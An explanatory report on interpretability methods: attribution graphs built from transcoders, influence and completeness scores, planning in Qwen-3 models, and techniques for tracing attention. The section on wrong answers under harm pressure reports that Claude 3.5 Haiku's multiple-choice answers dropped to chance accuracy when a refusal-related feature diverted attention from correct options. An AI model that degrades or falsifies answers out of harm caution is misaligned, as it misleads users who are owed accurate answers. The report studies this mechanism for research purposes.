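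### A replacement that is linear on one prompt

The first step replaces every MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction, while attention and normalisation run as usual. The resulting replacement model accepts any text, but it matched 50% of the 18-layer model's predictions, which is not accurate enough to stand in for the original.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. First, they add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the MLP's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. If an MLP outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the transcoder reconstructs (1.7, 1.2), the error term is (0.3, −0.2). Second, they run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed in the local replacement model.

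On this prompt, every activation and logit in the local replacement model now matches the original model's. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder works the way the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point.

The two changes also make the effects between features linear. A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, and a threshold is then applied to get its activation. In the local replacement model, the stream is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs and error terms. Attention heads move some of these vectors between positions, but with the attention weights fixed, each move is multiplication by a constant matrix. Normalisation becomes division by a constant.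 The pre-activation is therefore a sum of linear contributions from the token embeddings, earlier features and error terms.

Because transcoder features bypass the MLPs' nonlinear function, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold, and every edge into a feature ends just before that threshold is applied. The tradeoff is that the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what the heads carried between positions but not why they attended where they did.

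### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | An input token at its position | No | Yes |
| Feature | A feature active at one position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of a candidate next token | Yes | No |

A feature active at two positions appears as two nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the transcoder does not account for them, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

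The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

Here a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w_s→t is a virtual weight. It is "virtual" because no single number in the model corresponds to it. It adds up all the linear routes by which the source's output can reach the target, through the residual stream and through any sequence of attention heads. For a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers:

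w_s→t = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · (J_ℓ e_t)

The vector d_s,ℓ is what the source adds to the residual stream at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e_t is the vector the target uses to read the stream. The matrix J_ℓ combines all the routes from the source's output at layer ℓ to the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target.

Suppose a source feature in layer 1 writes (1, 0) to layer 1 and (0, 1) to layer 2, and a target feature in layer 3 at the same position reads with (0.5, 1). If we ignore normalisation, the virtual weight is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the source has an activation of 2, the edge weight is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the target is instead at a later position, and the only route to it is a head in layer 3 that gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.4 and copies the vector unchanged, the edge weight is 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2.

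A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edge weights, each of which is the contribution of one earlier node. If the weights are 3.0, 1.2 and −0.7, the pre-activation is 3.5.

To calculate all the edges into one node, the method starts from the vector that node uses to read the residual stream and makes one backward pass through the linear network. It then takes the dot product of the result with the vector each earlier node wrote to the stream. Repeating this for every feature and output gives the whole graph, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. Edge attribution patching also uses gradients, but its scores only approximate the effect of a patch. The edges of an attribution graph are exact direct effects, but only within the local replacement model and with attention held fixed.

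### Influence along paths

Edges show only direct effects, and a token may influence the logit mainly through a chain of features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value and divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they add up to 1. They store these shares in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The influence of every node on every other is then

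B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers paths with one edge, A² covers paths with two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along its edges. The logit's row in B gives each node's influence on the prediction. If the graph has several output nodes, the method averages their rows, weighted by probability.

Here is a small graph with two tokens (x1 and x2), one error node (e), two features (f1 and f2) and one logit. Each row shows where a node's input comes from:

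| Target | x1 | x2 | e | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1.0 | – | – | – | – |
| f2 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |
| Logit | – | 0.1 | – | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the shares along each path gives the influences on the logit:

| Edges in the path | x1 | x2 | e | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
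| Total influence | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The token x1 has more influence on the logit than x2, even though x2 has a direct edge to the logit and x1 does not. Half of x1's influence goes through f1 alone, and the other half goes through f1 and then f2. The influences of x1, x2 and e add up to 1 because every path back from the logit ends at a token or an error node.

Since the calculation uses absolute values, it measures the size of an influence and ignores its direction. If one feature adds 3 to the logit and another subtracts 3, each gets half of the influence, even though their effects cancel. Influence helps the analyst choose which nodes to examine, but the analyst must check the signed edges to see whether those nodes raised or lowered the logit.

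### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from tokens and features rather than unexplained error. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies these scores to graphs of whole conversations and defines them much as this report does.

The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence that starts at a token and reaches the logit through features. In the small graph, it is 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88. The other 0.12 starts at the error node.

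The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of input that comes from features or tokens, and then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the logit. If the logit itself has a weight of 1:

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| f2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| f1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
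| Total | 2.2 | | 2.08 |

The completeness score is 2.08 / 2.2, or about 0.95. It is more lenient than the replacement score, which excludes influence that starts at an error, however well features explain the later steps. The completeness score gives partial credit in such cases, since an error far back in a long chain makes only one step incomplete.

Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, the scores for a subgraph count only the features the user has grouped, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Someone who groups fewer features will get lower scores from the same graph.

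A high score also doesn't mean that the transcoder reproduces the model's outputs well. In a joint review by five organisations that had worked on the method, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe trying to improve a GPT-2 transcoder by training it to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The scores measure how much influence passes through features, which can increase even when next-token predictions become less accurate.

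### Pruning

The full graph is too large to read. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token on average, so a prompt of 20 tokens would have about 4,700 feature nodes. Even short prompts can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two stages:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the logit, and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total.
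2. Recalculate influence in the smaller graph. Score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges that account for about 98% of the total.

With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model continues with "SG", they report how the node threshold affects the result:

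| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, but going from 55 to 27 causes a drop of 0.12 even though it removes far fewer nodes. The default therefore loses a good deal of completeness in exchange for a graph that a person can examine node by node.

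Removed nodes count as errors when we score a pruned graph. For example, if we removed f1 from the small graph, the replacement score would fall from 0.88 to 0.28, because only the paths from x2 would remain. Completeness would fall from 0.95 to 0.55.

The simplified diagrams in the paper leave out still more, including parts that the model needs but readers would find uninteresting, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues did not score the diagrams for this reason, so a completeness of 0.70 for a pruned graph doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

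For longer prompts, the method can build only part of the graph. It starts at the logits, calculates the edges into the most influential nodes found so far, and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes. It treats unexplored nodes as errors in the meantime.

### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

The method works with either kind of transcoder, and even with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10 million features each, and give these figures for two example prompts:

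| Measure | Prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Path length is the average number of edges between a token and the logit, weighted by influence. In the small graph above, it is about 2.2. Cross-layer graphs have shorter paths mainly because one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicate features.

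The two completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart, possibly because of path length. The per-layer transcoders do nearly as well at each step, but their graphs have more steps at which influence can be lost to errors. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps, but only 41% after four.

On a test set of 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns. The joint review found the same ranking in GPT-2, even when the transcoders had equal numbers of parameters, but it describes the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse". The size of the gap matters in practice because per-layer transcoders take less compute to train and are available for more models.

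### Reading the acronym graph

The graph behind the acronym example shows in more detail how the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The model's vocabulary has a special token for capital letters, so what it actually predicts is the single token "dag". From the tokens to the logit, the graph reads as follows:

1. The embeddings of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for those words at their own positions. Three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases or contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them, because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.
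2. Attention heads carry the outputs of these features to the last position. There they activate features that promote a letter in a particular place in the acronym, such as D in first place or A in second.
3. These letter features activate features for longer pieces. One group promotes continuations that start with "DA", and receives input from both the "Digital" and the "Analytics" paths. Another promotes "DAG" as a whole.
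4. The letter features and the "DAG" feature raise the logit of "DAG", along with the features for being partway through an acronym.

Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the logit, representing routes on which attention heads carry the features' output to the final stream without passing through any later feature. For "Analytics", these direct routes matter less than the indirect ones, most of which go through features in layer 13 or later.

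The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym, and the graph shows a plausible way for it to build one from separate letters. An analyst can also test predictions based on the order of steps. For instance, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken the features for D, and it did.

A second graph shows why it helps to include several candidate outputs. The same model continues "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at a probability of 65%. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and activates features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Both paths would seem to explain the answer if "basketball" were the only output in the graph. Including "football" shows that only the second path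 raises "basketball" relative to "football".

### Connections that hold across prompts

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model calculates 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model does addition in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare graphs for many related prompts.

However, part of each edge is the same on every prompt. When one feature affects another at the same position without going through an attention head, the virtual weight between them depends only on the two features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to use these weights to describe the replacement model as a whole.

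The main obstacle was interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active on the same text. Among the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many were to features with no clear relation to games. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

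adjusted weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over a large set of texts. If two features are never active together, the average of their product is zero, and so is the adjusted weight. With this adjustment, more of the connections made sense. But it also removes connections through which one feature reliably keeps another inactive, because those two features are never active together.

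Arithmetic gave clearer results because the researchers could restrict the analysis to features active on addition problems. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Most connections among the addition features were similarly easy to interpret, which suggests that interference is a smaller problem in narrow domains.

### Making graphs for open models

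In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source version of the method. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025), describes the graphs as only "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), takes a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders for that model, and returns a graph that the user can prune, label and test in a browser.

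By default, the library attributes from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It subtracts the average unembedding vector from each token's unembedding vector, so a feature that raises every logit equally gets no attribution. The user can also attribute from a logit difference.

A graphics card with 15 GB of memory is enough to compute an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and larger models need up to 40 GB. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) report in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that computing a graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

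As a demonstration, the developers repeated an experiment from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, "Austin", like the graph for the much larger Claude model.

The choice of models depends on which ones have trained transcoders. The library at first supported only Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and its developers then added Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page later also listed per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. People can make graphs for some models on Neuronpedia without writing code, and the joint review counted more than 7,000 made there. For Qwen3-1.7B, the site also offers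 graphs with added nodes for attention, which Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* credits to a team at Fudan University.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe a library for training a cross-layer transcoder when a model doesn't already have one. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. The library then passes the transcoder to circuit-tracer, which makes the attribution graphs.

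Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 across GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are higher than the 0.61 and 0.80 in Anthropic's example, but the figures come from different models and prompts. Draye and colleagues also tried training transcoders directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable, so they continue to minimise reconstruction error.

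### Planning in Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer for what they call the largest study of feature circuits in open models. They asked whether language models choose a word in advance and then write towards it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the word after it.

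They set two conditions for planning. The model must contain a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). A probe that can predict the later word from the model's activations would not be enough to show planning.

They studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks:

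| Task | Example | Should continue with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "Someone who handles financial records is" | "an accountant" | 458 |
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | "is 1" | 360 |
| "el" or "la" | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | "el pulpo" | 411 |

On the first task, every model chose "a" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models also chose "a" in every case that required "an". Accuracy on "an" rose with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

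Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to make a graph for every example, and labelled a sample of the graphs by hand. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph for the accountant prompt has features for accounting that are active at "is", before the model has written "an" or "accountant". These features activate others that promote "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". To find such planning features in the other graphs, the researchers wrote a rule that selects features that are active at the last position and either promote the planned word or respond strongly to texts that contain it.

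More influence passed through the planning features when a model correctly chose "an" than when it wrongly chose "a", but their share of the total was small even in the correct cases. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the remaining influence came from features that raise the logits of both articles about equally. If so, attributing from the logit of "an" minus that of "a" would cancel most of that influence and give the planning features a larger share.

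The interventions are stronger evidence. Setting the planning features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" in cases where they had chosen it correctly. Multiplying the features by five in cases where models had been wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

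To test whether the accounting features simply raise the logit of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, as the graphs indicate. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but this is hard to reconcile with the second task, where the models planned for phrases such as "is 1 dog left".

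The mid-sized models had planning features but used them unreliably. When a model failed to choose "an", far fewer of these features were active than when it succeeded.

Planning further ahead was rare. The researchers gave the models 985 first lines of rhyming couplets and, for up to 100 couplets per model, traced the word that completed the rhyme. In the larger models, features for the sound of the rhyme were active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, attention heads attended back to that position and copied the rhyme forward. Because the graphs hold attention fixed, Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to establish why the heads attended there.

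They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%, so these features determine how the line ends. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't suit the new ending any better than the original words did. The models showed forward planning, in which they represent a rhyme before reaching it, but no clear evidence of backward planning, in which that rhyme shapes the words before it. Anthropic's researchers had found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" shaped the line that ended in that word.

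Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with model size and that forward planning develops before backward planning. Their evidence comes from a single model family, because no transcoders were available for similarly capable models from other developers.

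## Explaining why attention moved the information

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given, which for some prompts leaves out the most important step. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Sally" next. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt, a strong edge runs directly from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows where the name came from, but not why attention heads attended to that position instead of "visiting" or "sad".

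The gap is more serious for multiple-choice questions. Another prompt is a question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it ends just before the letter of the answer. Haiku writes "B", and the graph has a direct edge from "B" features at option B to the "B" logit. If the model had wrongly answered "A", the graph could have looked the same with "A" in place of "B".

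The graph also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because each edge sums the contributions of all heads and all chains of heads (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

### Induction heads

The usual explanation for the "Aunt Sally" prediction is an induction head. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and raises the logit of B. It can't do this alone, because the token embedding at "Sally" contains no information about the word before it. Two heads have to work in sequence:

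1. At the first "Sally", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes to the residual stream that the last token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's QK circuit looks for a position that follows an "Aunt", and finds "Sally".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", where it raises the logit.

Researchers call the link between the first two steps K-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. A graph with frozen attention can include the previous-token head's edge, but it can't connect that edge to the prediction, because the connection runs through an attention score.

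The matched tokens can be related rather than identical. In *HeadVis*, a tool for studying attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match words across languages, match antonyms, or match "aunt" with "uncle". One head matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. The main query-side feature responds to an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature responds to a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only the QK circuit is "fuzzy".

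### Why the causes come in pairs

Inside a frozen graph, every cause contributes an amount of its own, and the amounts add up. An attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is attending (the query side) and one from the position it might attend to (the key side). If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j)

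Here a_i and f_i are the activation and vector of a feature on the query side, and b_j and g_j are those of a feature on the key side. With 100 active features at each position, one attention score in one head has 10,000 terms.

Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary". Two kinds of pair draw attention to "Sue". With invented numbers, the terms might look like this:

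| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Almost all of the 5.3 score comes from the two matching pairs. Neither feature in a pair has an effect without the other, so suppressing either one removes the pair's whole term. It would be misleading to attribute the effect entirely to "Mary" on the query side or to "token after Mary" on the key side.

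The score still doesn't determine how much attention "Sue" gets, because the softmax also depends on the scores at other positions. If the only significant competing score is 3.3, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention that the two positions share, and removing the term of 2.0 cuts that to 50%. If the competing score is 0.3, the same removal only lowers the share from 99% to 95%. The importance of a pair therefore depends on the scores at unrelated positions.

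### QK attributions

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method for calculating these terms in a real model. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, because the QK circuit reads the whole stream and not just the MLP outputs. They multiply out the score as above, including a constant term and a reconstruction error on both the query and key sides so that the terms sum exactly to the score. This gives a list of feature pairs ranked by the size of their terms, which they call QK attributions.

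To know which heads to examine, they also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge. This is impractical in a transcoder graph, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Their solution is to draw edges only between features in adjacent layers, so that information can pass through at most one head per edge. For a source feature s and a target feature t:

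loading of head h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) × (attention of h from t's position to s's position)

The a terms are activations and the v terms are the features' vectors. The drawback is that, unlike with transcoders, edges through MLPs are not linear, so they may describe the model's behaviour only very close to that one prompt.

For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the name to the final position. Their attention scores came from a tendency to attend to any name and a tendency to attend to the names of aunts and uncles. The information that Sally is an aunt came from earlier heads, which attended from the first "Sally" to the first "Aunt". They did so mainly because a "first name" feature on the query side matched a "title preceding name" feature on the key side, which also responds to words like "Mr." This differs from the textbook account, in which the earlier head attends one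 position back. But Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of their analysis, so they haven't shown that position is unimportant.

To test the explanation, they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the heads they had identified. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but needed fewer than half as many interventions when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that later heads normally start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop, like the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

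In the multiple-choice case, the heads that fetched "B" attended to it because a "correct answer" feature was active on the key side. This feature matched a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also matched the constant term on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature on option B and injecting it into A or C. They could not fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war both contribute, but error nodes obscure what other positions contribute.

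Some computations happen almost entirely in the choice of where to attend. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and if the question says red, it answers "No". In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the answer, but the differences between those features don't explain why the answers differ. The answers differ because different attention heads attend to "banana". Concordance heads attend to it when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads flipped the answer to "No".

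The same heads appear to check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature for numbers that go up in fives was active at "23" and matched the "5". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first calculates 23 and then compares it with the stated answer.

However, QK attributions explain attention scores but not the competition between positions. The method calculates the terms for every position, including negative terms, but an analyst has to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend to a competing position.

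An explanation of one score also may not carry over to other prompts. Luger and colleagues studied a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Individual attributions suggested that it would do this for any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a cut-off the attributions had not indicated. They also examined one of the multiple-choice heads on ordinary text, and its strongest examples included no multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, and choosing an answer is one case of this.

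### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used the multiple-choice mechanism to explain a failure. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without these statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level, when they were included.

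Of the three explanations considered, only interference with attention itself remained possible. The model had not generally stopped recognising the right answer, because the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in all but 7% of cases. Nor were the usual heads still selecting the right option, with a later component reversing the choice. In that case the heads would have kept attending mostly to the right option, but they often attended to the wrong one.

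QK attributions showed that the usual pair, "correct answer" and "about to answer", still raised the score of the right option, but a second pair lowered it. The query-side feature in this second pair, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", normally responds when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. The key-side features respond to harmful phrases. In one of the heads, the pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with "correct answer" features, so the heads attended less to text that seemed harmful, whether or not it was correct. This could leave the right option with less attention than the wrong one.

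Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and so did suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads. The second experiment is more informative because a refusal feature could affect an answer in many ways, and this intervention changes only where those heads attend.

The key side is less clear. Suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. They also found that the refusal feature interacts with reconstruction errors, which they can't interpret. The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, answered all the questions correctly even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether the later training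 created this mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

### Attention superposition and Lorsa

All of this assumes that heads can be interpreted individually, which may not be true for two reasons. First, a head can do several unrelated jobs. For example, the head that connects the parts of a year also connects the parts of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. Second, a single job may be spread over several heads, none of which can be understood alone. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features spread over neurons. If it is common, reading QK attributions one head at a time could mislead, because each head's score would mix parts of several jobs.

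The evidence for attention superposition is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using a learned mixture of the model's own attention patterns. When they limited each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They consider this moderate evidence. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

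Multi-token transcoders inherit their attention patterns from the model, so they can't explain them. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, learns its own. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each one reads a single direction w_v from earlier positions and writes a single direction w_o:

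z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

output at position i = z_i w_o

Only the heads with the largest z values contribute at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads in each layer, and 128 of them are active per token.

In the addition problem "36+62=", three Lorsa heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. In automated tests on a smaller model, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features.

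He and colleagues report that about 25% of their learned units draw on several of the model's original heads. This is weaker evidence of attention superposition than it sounds. Their example is a unit that repeats the word "you", which is split almost equally between two heads in the same layer. Both are induction heads that an analyst could identify separately, whereas Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to see in any one head and emerges only from several together.

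In February 2026, the same team at Fudan University announced Complete Replacement Models in *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software library. These models use transcoders in place of the MLPs and Lorsa in place of attention, so an attribution graph can have nodes for both. In the version for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a user can select an attention node and see which query-side and key-side features contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs.

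These nodes fill the gap in the graph with a learned substitute. Lorsa's attention patterns can differ from the model's, so a Lorsa head may have attended to "Sally" for a different reason than the model did. Its QK circuits are also as large as the originals, because performance dropped when He and colleagues made them smaller. Groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share each circuit. Luger and colleagues point out that the single output direction also forces a head that can copy any word to be split into many units, such as one for repeating "you" and another for repeating last names, even if copying is one operation in the model.

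### ACC++: tracing attention in the original model

Franco, Rohr and colleagues avoid training a substitute. Their method, ACC++, which they published in 2026 as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, uses only the model's weights and one forward pass. It starts by splitting a head's QK matrix into separate channels with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition:

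score = Σ_k (x_q · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

Each channel k compares one direction u_k at the attending position with one direction v_k at the attended position, and σ_k is its strength. To explain why a head attended from one token to another, ACC++ works as follows:

1. Split the residual stream at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each channel. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
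3. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove them from the top of the list until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

The method does the same at the attended position. It starts with the components that directly affect the chosen logits and repeats the process for each attention link it finds. Because it measures the weight after the softmax, it accounts for competition between positions, unlike QK attributions. This also makes the graphs smaller. On IOI sentences in Gemma 2 2B, the average graph had 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for the earlier version of the method, which used a linear approximation to the softmax.

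In the prompt "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit add a signal to "Kelly" that was automatically described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. A name mover head then uses this signal to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first in the pair, the same head instead relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Averaging the circuit over both kinds of sentence would make the head appear to have a single role.

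Franco and colleagues also traced Gemma 2 2B on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In layer 17, an MLP writes a signal at the last token that makes a head in the next layer look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and retrieves "Austin". The trace identifies the head and MLP involved, which a graph of features doesn't do. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal, so it can't explain the step from Dallas to Texas if an MLP performs it.

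Many of the signals are also hard to describe. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a description of each one, then tested whether a judge accepted it more often for texts that strongly activate the signal than for random texts. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is lenient, and they intended it only to separate signals from noise. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim and uses a contrastive method to look for small, interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys match.

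### Training a model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead change the model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, they give every attention link a gate that is either open or closed, then continue training the model to use as few open gates as possible while keeping its loss close to a target. The sparse GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links on average, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

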